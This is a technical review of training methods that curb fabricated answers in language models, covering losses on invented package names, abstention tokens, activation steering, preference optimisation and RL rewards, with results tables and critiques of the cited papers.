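Masking only keeps a model from learning a false statement. If the model already produces the statement, the loss has to make it less likely. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) applies such a loss to software packages, which are collections of ready-made code that programmers install by name. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names, attach harmful code and wait for someone to follow the model's advice.

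This kind of fabrication is unusually easy to check, because every package in the official Python registry is on a public list. Spracklen and colleagues have the model write code and state which packages it needs. They look up each name and give the tokens one of three treatments:

$$
\mathcal{L} = 1.00\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real names}} + 1.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{invented names}} + 1.00\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other tokens}}
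$$

The first and last terms are cross-entropy. The last one holds the rest of the text steady, and without it an early version lost much of its coding ability. The middle term comes from a method called negative preference optimisation. For an invented name, let *r* be its current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{invented names}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta\log r) = \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)
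$$

where σ is the function that turns a number into a probability, σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), and β sets the strength. With β at 1, the downward push on the name's log probability is *r*/(1 + *r*). It starts at 0.50, falls to 0.09 when the name is a tenth as probable as at first, and to 0.01 when it is a hundredth as probable. The simplest alternative, gradient ascent, runs cross-entropy in reverse. Its downward push on the target's score is 1 − *p*, which grows as the token becomes rarer and never fades, so it can damage the model.

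Training repeats this cycle with fresh output from the model. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and training continues on the new wording. With six rewordings per prompt, the rate of invented names fell to 3.9%, compared with over 10% without rewording. Spracklen and colleagues tested two coding assistants from the DeepSeek-Coder family. The first figure in each cell is the share of recommended packages that don't exist, and the second is the average coding score, both in percent.

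| Training | 7B model | 16B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 / 67.0 | 27.8 / 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2 / 67.0 | 13.8 / 77.4 |
| Full method | 2.6 / 68.6 | 6.1 / 73.2 |
| Without the term for invented names | 12.1 / 68.1 | 24.1 / 64.0 |
| Without the term for real names | 12.4 / 68.7 | 7.1 / 62.0 |

The full method removed 88% of invented names on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one. On the smaller model, neither part of the loss, penalizing invented names or reinforcing real ones, removed much more than half of the invented names alone. On the larger model, the penalty accounted for nearly all of the reduction, while reinforcing real names mainly protected coding ability. Gradient ascent did better than its reputation suggests, since it hardly affected the coding scores.

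It makes sense that both terms are needed, because probability taken from one token has to go to others. If training lowers the probability of "July" for a person whose birthday is unknown, the other eleven months become more probable and the model still guesses. In one example, the invented packages `wsgi` and `asgi` disappeared during training, and the real packages `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` replaced them.

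The tests give limited evidence that the method generalises. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 coding tasks, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on 40 rewordings of the same tasks. They describe the change as confined to packages, but on the 7B model the KL divergence from the original was 0.99 on general instructions, compared with 1.42 on package questions and 0.08 on code. Answers to general instructions therefore changed a good deal, but they measured only coding ability. The method also needs a complete and trustworthy list of package names. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, it will appear on the list as real, and training will reinforce it.

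For questions without such a list, Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, use datasets that pair each question with a false answer *h* and a correct one *f*. Their loss also includes an abstention *a*:

$$
\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathrm{CE}(a) + \mu\,\mathrm{CE}(f) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(h) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})
$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the answer in brackets, and *p*_ref is the original model's output probabilities. μ rises during training, so the model learns first to abstain and then to answer. The minus sign makes the third term gradient ascent, which has no natural stopping point, so the KL term is needed to limit the damage. A second loss, on 27,000 ordinary trivia questions, is meant to preserve factual recall.

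Siddiqui and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and train only 40 vectors placed in front of the user's question. For Gemma 3 12B, these vectors contain about 0.009% as many numbers as the model has weights. They report that this generally gives better F-scores on Gemma and Llama models than written instructions to be careful. The written instructions involve no training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from penalising false answers.

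### A token for "I don't know"

Another place for the probability taken from wrong answers is a token that stands for ignorance. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add one to the vocabulary, here called the IDK token. Whenever the correct token is not the model's most probable one, they shift part of the training target to it:

$$
\text{target} = (1-\lambda)\,[\text{correct token}] + \lambda\,[\text{IDK}], \qquad \lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\max}}\right)
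$$

Here *p*_max is the probability of the model's most probable token. If the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to Chad and 0.20 to Mali after "Timbuktu is in", λ is 0.3, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy against a target of 70% Mali and 30% IDK. The factor of one half ensures that IDK never gets a larger share of the target than the correct token. When the most probable token is correct, λ is 0, and an extra term, −log(1 − *p*_IDK), discourages needless use of IDK.

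λ measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the model's top prediction, although Cohen and colleagues call it an uncertainty factor. It is close to one half when the model is confidently wrong and close to zero when the model spreads its guesses evenly.

The loss can still teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know a person's birth month. No month gets more than a small share of the target, so IDK can become the most probable token with only a modest probability. λ then grows because each month's probability is low relative to IDK's. If the months are equally common and λ is held fixed in each update, the loss balances at about 45% for IDK and under 5% for each month. The most probable reply is then IDK, even though nobody labelled these people as unknown.

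This training needs no questions and no test of what the model knows. Cohen and colleagues continued the pre-training of Mistral 7B on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, then asked it to complete factual sentences. They compared the trained model with a method that requires no training, which samples several answers and gives one only if more than half agree in meaning. Each cell shows correct and wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from their reported precision and recall.

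| Test | Original model | Agreement between samples | IDK token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 / 51.9 | 38.9 / 16.6 | 40.6 / 16.5 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 / 48.0 | 52.5 / 24.1 | 52.0 / 19.7 |
| PopQA | 35.5 / 64.5 | 20.4 / 9.3 | 20.5 / 5.7 |

On TriviaQA, the token removed more than half of the wrong answers without reducing the correct ones. On PopQA, it removed over 90% of the wrong answers but also 42% of the correct ones, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a small loss of knowledge. Checking repeated answers for agreement did almost as well, so much of the new loss's practical value is that the model needs to answer only once. In the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, the share of questions answered correctly collapsed.

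Cohen and colleagues expect developers to fine-tune such a model afterwards. But ordinary training answers never contain the new token, so cross-entropy would push its probability down. Selective abstention learning (SEAL), which Huang, Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the idea during SFT. According to Xu and colleagues, it adds a rejection token that the model can use when a training answer goes beyond its knowledge, plus a term that discourages rejection when the model could have predicted the answer. During generation, the method penalizes continuations that give the rejection token a high probability.

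Xu and colleagues tested SEAL alongside PRISM. SEAL's factual score was two points above that of ordinary SFT on Qwen3 8B, one point below it on Qwen3 4B and about equal on Llama 3.1 8B. The question-answering tests supplied passages, so the models had less need to abstain than they would have had on closed-book questions.

### Training activations instead of words

All these losses act on output probabilities, but work on the circuit for answering and abstaining suggests that a model may already represent uncertainty internally without it affecting the answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) train that internal signal directly with a method called CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning).

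They first sample ten answers to each question. Seven or more correct answers make it known, seven or more wrong answers make it unknown, and they leave out the rest. For each question *x*, they record the activations *a*(*x*) in one chosen layer at the question's last token, a long list of numbers. If *ā*_known and *ā*_unknown are the averages of the two groups, the loss for an unknown question is

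$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{unknown}} = \left\| a(x) - t(x) \right\|^2, \qquad t(x) = a_0(x) + \alpha\,(\bar a_{\text{unknown}} - \bar a_{\text{known}})
$$

where *a*₀(*x*) is the activation before training and α sets the size of the shift. Known questions get the same loss with the shift reversed. In an invented example with a single number, known questions average 1 and unknown questions −1. With α at 0.5, training moves every unknown question down by 1 and every known question up by 1, which doubles the gap between the groups. The loss involves no answer text at all. It relies on the rest of the network to turn a clearer internal signal into an abstention, and the original model could already do this for about half of its unknown trivia questions.

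Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with SFT, preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning (GRPO), using the same split between known and unknown questions for all four. They trained the models on trivia questions based on Wikipedia, and the figures below come from questions based on other web pages.

| Training | Unknown questions answered wrongly | Known questions refused | Accuracy on known questions |
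|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| SFT | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |

The four methods differ by only three points in wrong answers to unknown questions. CASAL makes fewer needless refusals than the others and matched their results with 640 training examples instead of 12,800. Because it trains only part of a single layer, it also needs about a thirtieth of the computation per token that LoRA does. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Knowing which questions the model can answer seems to matter more for reducing fabrication than the choice of loss function.

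Yang and colleagues also trained on trivia and tested on a different dataset. The model trained with CASAL answered 11.7% of the unknown questions wrongly, compared with 23.1% for the one trained with SFT. The reported drop from 50.7% before training is less reliable. The original model's wrong-answer rate and accuracy match its figures for web-based trivia to the second decimal place, which suggests a copying error. CASAL also worked on models that answer questions about images, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it on long answers or reasoning models.

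### What each loss needs, and what it costs

No experiment compares all these losses on the same model. They also need very different information before training starts.

| Method | Information needed | Measured cost | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − *p* loss | None beyond the training answers | Worse results on unfamiliar tasks and complex reasoning | Mathematics, medicine, puzzles and code, without a measure of fabrication |
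| PRISM | A risk score for every sentence | Little change in general ability | Questions with passages supplied |
| Masking in self-checks | Correct answers, plus judgements of the intermediate ones | More wrong answers in five of eight models, compared with no masking | Short factual questions |
| Loss on package names | A complete list of real names | Four points of coding ability on the 16B model, and changed answers to general instructions | Package recommendations |
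| IDK token | Ordinary text only | From none to 42% of correct answers | Short completions and multiple-choice questions |
| CASAL | Which questions the model can answer | About six points of accuracy on known trivia questions | Short questions, with and without images |

The methods that need the least information have the weakest evidence or could lose the most correct answers. The loss on package names removed most invented names from the 7B model's answers without lowering its average coding score, but few kinds of fact come with a complete list. Citations and the functions of a programming library are plausible next candidates because existing databases could confirm them. A database covers some of the facts in a biography but misses many others. None of the main fabrication results for these losses come from biographies, which were researchers' most common test for filtered and rewritten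 answers.

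## What does training on preferences between answers do to factual accuracy?

Preference training raises the probability of one answer relative to another. This can make a fabrication less likely, but only if the judges rated the fabricated answer worse.

### How one pair changes the model

Developers used to train a separate reward model on human comparisons and then run RL against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on the pairs directly. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l, the loss is

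$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)
$$

*p*_ref is the probability under a copy of the model saved before this stage, usually the SFT model, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to that copy. Each step pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down with equal strength, β × (1 − the σ term).

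In an invented pair, the prompt is "Who was Lili Boulanger?" and a judge prefers answer A.

- **Answer A:** She was a French composer. She won the Prix de Rome in 1913. She died in 1920.
- **Answer B:** She was the sister of the teacher Nadia Boulanger. She was born in Lyon.

The last sentence of each answer is false, because Boulanger was born in Paris and died in 1918. With β at 1, the loss changes as follows.

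| | A's probability, relative to the saved copy | B's probability, relative to the saved copy | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A rises and B falls | 2 | 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Both fall | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Like cross-entropy, this loss has no term for truth. It pushes up the probability of the wrong year of death along with the rest of A, and pushes down that of the true statement about Nadia along with the rest of B. The loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as the last row shows. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair, which may be true or false.

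Preference training teaches a model from the difference between two answers, which can have a very different effect from imitating the better one. *Olmo 3* (2025) paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. A 7B model initially averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on the stronger model's answers lowered that average to 64.5, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, but not fabrication.

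### When judges prefer detail

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an annotator can reward a falsehood. Of two answers to a question about the capital of Australia, one confidently names Sydney and praises the city, while the other just says "Canberra." An annotator who likes fluent, confident answers may choose the Sydney answer.

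Judges who favour detail can increase fabrication even if they never choose an obviously false answer, because longer answers make more claims. Lin and colleagues had an SFT version of Llama 2 70B grade its own answers on how well they followed instructions, then used the grades to make DPO pairs. The resulting model beat the SFT model in 72.9% of comparisons on general instructions, where its answers were 64% longer. On biographies, true claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6 per answer and false ones from 26.8 to 35.0. About 30% of the additional claims were true, compared with 44% of the claims before DPO.

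Chaduvula and colleagues saw a similar but less consistent effect in seven open assistants with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o mini to score the factual reliability of answers out of 10. After ordinary DPO on general preference data, the share of answers scoring below 5 rose in five models and fell in two. It rose from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2 7B and fell from 42.4% to 30.2% in Qwen3 8B.

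Their remedy uses GPT-4o mini to label every answer as factual or hallucinated. If a hallucinated answer is marked as preferred to a factual one, they swap the two. They also change the loss so that a factual answer must gain a much larger lead over a hallucinated one before the training signal weakens. This lowered Qwen3 8B's rate to 8.4% and left six of the seven models below their original rates, but Gemma 2 2B's rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so the gains may partly reflect its own biases.

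### Ranking answers by accuracy

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of training on preference pairs ranked only by accuracy. They had Llama 1 7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They then paired each response with every other response to the same prompt, giving up to 45 pairs per person, and marked the one with the higher truthfulness score as preferred.

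Tian and colleagues computed the score in two ways. One is FActScore, with Wikipedia as the source, and the other needs no reference text. In the second, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of those answers that match the most common one, so 18 out of 20 gives 0.9. The full response gets the average score of its claims. This measures how sure the model is about the subject of a claim, but as they describe it, the method does not check whether the most common answer agrees with the claim. If the 18 answers are all "cello", a claim that Ma plays the flute also scores 0.9.

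The table gives the number of true and false claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, tested on questions about other people and medical conditions. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's own assistant, trained on general human preferences.

| Training | Biographies: true / false | Medical answers: true / false |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |
| DPO, pairs ranked with Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
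| DPO, pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

Training on answers ranked with Wikipedia cut false claims in biographies by more than half and increased true ones. The people in the test did not appear in the training pairs, so most of the additional facts must have come from what the model already knew. Training on answers ranked by confidence removed nearly as many false claims from biographies but added no true ones. On Llama 1, it slightly increased false medical claims, from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer.

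Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results, so they also paid people to check Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. These checkers found that training on pairs ranked using Wikipedia raised accuracy from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely learned to score well on FActScore.

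The experiment covered only 7B models, each trained for a narrow task. The answers also became less conversational. The same training had a smaller effect on Llama 2 Chat, cutting false claims from 6.4 to 4.1 in biographies but only from 5.5 to 5.3 in medical answers.

### Combining accuracy with helpfulness

A general assistant should also follow instructions well, so Lin and colleagues used the preference stage of FLAME, which follows their supervised stage, to train for both accuracy and instruction following. The model writes four answers to each prompt and grades them for instruction following, which gives one set of preference pairs. For prompts that call for facts, a checker with access to documents also measures the share of correct claims in each answer. The most and least accurate answers form a second pair, unless their instruction-following grades differ by more than half a point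 on a five-point scale. DPO then trains the model on both sets.

The win rates below compare each Llama 2 70B model with the one in the second row, which had ordinary SFT and helpfulness pairs.

| Supervised stage | Preference pairs | Biographies: true / false claims | Biographies: FActScore | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 21.1 / 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
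| Ordinary | Accuracy | 19.8 / 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| Ordinary | Both | 23.7 / 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| FLAME | None | 19.9 / 19.5 | 49.5% | 29.1% |
| FLAME | Both | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

The model trained with the full FLAME method made more true claims and fewer false ones than the model trained with the ordinary combination of SFT and helpfulness pairs, without a loss in win rate. But it still made nine more false claims per biography than the model from FLAME's supervised stage. The accuracy pairs offset only part of the increase in false claims caused by training for detailed answers. They worked better on a broader set of factual prompts, where the score rose from 41.4% after the supervised stage to 48.7% after the full method.

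Pairs ranked by accuracy can also create the opposite bias, toward shorter answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. A model trained with DPO can learn this difference in length and produce much shorter answers.

Accuracy also depends on the source of the preferred answers. In a pilot with Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues ranked the model's own biographies by FActScore, and DPO on those rankings raised accuracy from 37.9% to 41.6%. When they instead preferred biographies written with retrieved documents over ones written from memory, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, although the preferred biographies were much more accurate. SFT on the same document-based biographies had lowered accuracy by only about two points. DPO probably did more harm because every pair favoured facts the model could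 not recall, so it learned to supply more detail without having the knowledge.

### Learning from individual sentences

DPO treats an answer as a single unit, so even accurate rankings reward some false sentences and penalise some true ones. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Mask-DPO*. They use ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations, to label every sentence, and prefer the answer with the larger share of correct sentences. The loss then counts only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one:

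$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{\substack{s\in y_w\\ s\text{ true}}}\log\frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(s)} - \sum_{\substack{s\in y_l\\ s\text{ false}}}\log\frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(s)}\right]\right)
$$

Each sentence's probability is conditional on the prompt and the sentences before it. For the pair about Lili Boulanger, this loss raises the probability of A's first two sentences and lowers the probability of B's claim about Lyon. It skips the wrong year of death and the true statement about Nadia.

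Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. The two evaluators below use different units, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

| Training | ANAH-v2: sentences correct / wrong | ANAH-v2: share correct | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 461 / 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 447 / 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
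| Mask-DPO | 548 / 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Ordinary DPO accounts for about two thirds of the gain on both ANAH-v2 and FActScore. Masking adds nine points on ANAH-v2 but only two on FActScore. FActScore is the more independent check, because ANAH-v2 was also used to select the training pairs.

On biographies, a task absent from the training data, Mask-DPO raised FActScore from 30.3% to 39.4%. False claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Tian and colleagues' method, applied to the same assistant, scored 38.0%, with 15.9 true claims and 24.0 false ones per answer. Which result is better depends on how much a missing fact harms the reader compared with a false one.

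Gu and colleagues also trained the model on pairs in which it had written the preferred answer with a reference document and the rejected answer without it. Its accuracy, as measured by ANAH-v2, dropped to 39.4%, below the original assistant's, and it wrote 2,224 sentences on the test questions, up from 937 before training. This fits the explanation that such pairs teach a model to add detail.

The Mask-DPO paper argues that the training changes the model's internal knowledge as well as its choice of answers. The most accurate of 256 sampled answers to each question averaged 94.1% accuracy for the trained model, compared with 81.0% for the original. But a model that only omits doubtful sentences would also do better on this test, so the result is weak evidence of new or corrected knowledge.

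### OLMo 3 after each stage of training

Becker and colleagues tested three published versions of OLMo 3's 7B assistant: one after SFT, one after DPO and one after RL. They asked each version for 500 biographies and for descriptions of the 500 subjects in WildHalu. The shares below exclude refusals, and the number of false claims is calculated from the number of supported claims and their share of all claims.

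| After | Biographies: share supported | Biographies: supported / false claims | Biographies: refusals | WildHalu: share supported | WildHalu: supported / false claims | WildHalu: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.7% | 4,638 / 10,500 | 9 | 77.9% | 6,939 / 2,000 | 7 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5,230 / 6,200 | 200 | 76.6% | 7,566 / 2,300 | 25 |
| RL | 51.8% | 4,860 / 4,500 | 229 | 78.5% | 7,235 / 2,000 | 29 |

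The later versions made far fewer false claims about people, so preference training does not always increase fabrication. However, much of the improvement in the share of claims that were supported may come from refusals, because the choice of people can greatly affect that share. The SFT version wrote about 31 claims per person. In the extreme case where all its supported claims concerned the 300 people whom the DPO version still described, skipping the other 200 would have raised its share from 31% to about 50%. Refusals cannot explain the increase in the number of supported claims, so the DPO version must also have written more true statements about some of the people it described.

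On WildHalu, where refusals stayed rare, the share of supported claims hardly changed. DPO added about 600 true claims and 300 false ones, and RL then removed about 300 of each.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the DPO loss, because each stage also used new training data. According to *Olmo 3*, the preference data for this assistant encouraged concise answers, unlike the pairs that made Lin and colleagues' model more verbose. The refusals may also come from the preferred answers. The official Qwen 3 4B assistant declined to write 243 of the same 500 biographies, and if the Qwen model that wrote the preferred answers also declined often, DPO could have trained this assistant to do the same, though neither paper tests this.

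On PopQA, which tests recall with short closed-book questions, the larger OLMo 3.1 32B assistant's accuracy rose from 23.7% after SFT to 28.5% after DPO, the preference stage. It then fell to 25.0% after RL, losing most of that gain.

Filtering the supervised training data is competitive with these later stages. OLMo 3 7B trained only with Recall Rewrite reached 82.7% on WildHalu, higher than any of the three official versions, and refused 40 subjects. On biographies, it scored 47.3%, between the DPO and RL versions. Becker and colleagues did not test whether preference training after Recall Rewrite would improve accuracy.

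## When does reinforcement learning increase fabrication, and which rewards reduce it?

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so the training data no longer has to supply facts the model may not know. Whether it learns to guess or to abstain depends mainly on the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

### When guessing pays

RL for reasoning usually gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever *p* is above zero.

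Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *c* points, while abstaining still earns 0. The average reward for answering is

$$
p - c\,(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c
$$

which is positive only when

$$
p > \frac{c}{1+c}
$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

On this scale, the version of Kang and colleagues' RL experiment that gave 0 for abstaining had a penalty of 1.5 and a threshold of 60%. This fits their finding that the model abstained on unfamiliar questions instead of guessing among four letters.

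Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks as well as training. They want graders to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can take more risks when the penalty is small. A benchmark affects a model only through the choices of developers who want a high score, whereas a training reward acts on the model directly. The rule also assumes that the model has a usable estimate of *p*. If its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a penalty can only make it answer less often, whether or not it would have been right. The threshold also describes what a rational agent would do, and Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that gradient training under the same rule can produce different behaviour.

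### One group of four answers

Many RL recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, a grader gives each answer a reward *r*, and training compares every answer with the rest of its group:

$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}
$$

Suppose a model answers "Which river flows through Cork?" four times. Training makes each answer more probable if its advantage, *A*, is positive and less probable if it is negative.

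| Answer | Reward without a penalty | Advantage | Reward with a penalty of 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Lee (right) | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| The Shannon (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| The Blackwater (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| I don't know | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as strongly as the two answers that name the wrong river. With the penalty, training reinforces "I don't know", though less strongly than the right answer.

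Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *TruthRL* that a reward that penalizes wrong answers discourages abstention in any group that contains a correct answer. By their formula, this is true only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. When wrong answers outnumber correct ones, the group's average reward is negative, so an abstention, which earns 0, has a positive advantage.

If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the reward without a penalty for wrong answers is 0 for every response, so the model learns nothing from the group. The reward with a penalty pushes the model towards abstaining. As Goldberg pointed out in 2023, neither reward affects abstention if the model never abstains.

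### Refusals lost in mathematics training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how the usual reward affects abstention. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often than before.

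Shi and colleagues report that this training can cut refusals by more than 80%. In the only case where their text gives both rates, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The model already failed to refuse most of these problems before RL, and RL made this worse. Only an exact "I don't know" in the answer box counted as a refusal, so the test may have missed replies that explained the flaw in other words.

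To restore refusals, researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn solvable problems into unsolvable ones. One altered problem gives the average of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard after someone erases one, and asks for the erased number. It no longer says that the numbers start at 1, so it has no single answer. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that 87% were properly unanswerable.

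Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and gave 1 point for refusing them. Each cell below shows the percentage after ordinary RL, then after RL with the unsolvable problems.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 70 → 70 | 55 → 47 |
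| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 72 → 72 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 43 → 40 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 70 → 70 | 57 → 47 |

The three larger models learned to refuse, usually with a small drop in accuracy. The drops were larger on the AMC set, but they are uncertain because it has only 40 problems. The 1.5B model hardly changed on word problems, and began refusing reliably only when unsolvable problems made up 30% of the training data. At 50%, however, Llama's average accuracy on the solvable test sets fell from about 36% to 25%.

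This reward gives nothing for admitting that a solvable problem is too hard, so refusing has the higher expected reward only when the chance that the problem has no answer exceeds the model's chance of solving it. The training therefore teaches a model to recognise faulty problems rather than gaps in its own knowledge. Shi and colleagues see evidence in the results on factual questions that the model also learned to recognise such gaps. But all of those questions were unanswerable, so a model that had learned to refuse anything outside mathematics would have scored just as well.

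### Do reasoning models fabricate more?

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, get much of their ability from this kind of RL. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six of them with similar models that lacked the reasoning training. The reasoning models had higher hallucination rates on the TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA benchmarks. Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning.

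They blame RL that rewards only the final answer, but just two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were themselves trained with large-scale RL. The other four were smaller models fine-tuned on R1's output (distillation), so their results are better evidence about SFT on another model's answers. HaluEval is also an indirect test of fabrication, since the model only judges which of two supplied answers is correct.

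Li and Ng offer three theoretical reasons for the effect. When correct answers are rare, the training signal is usually zero and occasionally large, which makes learning unstable. A model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal, so training does not correct it. These two points better explain why errors persist than why RL would add new ones. Their third point is that the model must keep its outputs varied to find correct answers, and varied outputs include more false statements. But Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cite several studies in which RL made outputs less varied. Li and Ng's remedy also scores each reasoning sentence against supplied evidence, and they report that it reduces hallucination.

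*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) instead finds that a complete pipeline (SFT on reasoning examples, then RL) generally reduces hallucination, while distillation alone or RL without SFT increases it. According to a later review, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), in a comparison of 12 pairs, all four models with a complete pipeline improved on both factual question sets, while the three trained with RL alone got worse on TriviaQA.

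DeepSeek-R1's results depend on the test. Its developers reported improved results on SimpleQA, but it did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on Li and Ng's benchmarks. A model can recall more facts and still write more false statements. Results for the later versions of OLMo 3 also varied by test. RL reduced the number of false claims in biographies but lowered accuracy on short factual questions.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RL, because the paired models also differ in data, rewards and training methods. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* recommends starting every run from the same saved model, changing only the reward, and repeating each run with several random seeds.

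### Giving abstention its own reward

Wei and colleagues' experiment comes close to that design. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B assistants on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with either a two-valued reward that treats abstentions as errors or a three-valued reward. The three-valued reward, which they call TruthRL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows right answers, wrong answers and abstentions per 100 questions, averaged over CRAG and three other datasets, with no documents supplied.

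| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0 | 21.3 / 78.7 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 |
| RL, two-valued reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 |
| RL, three-valued reward | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

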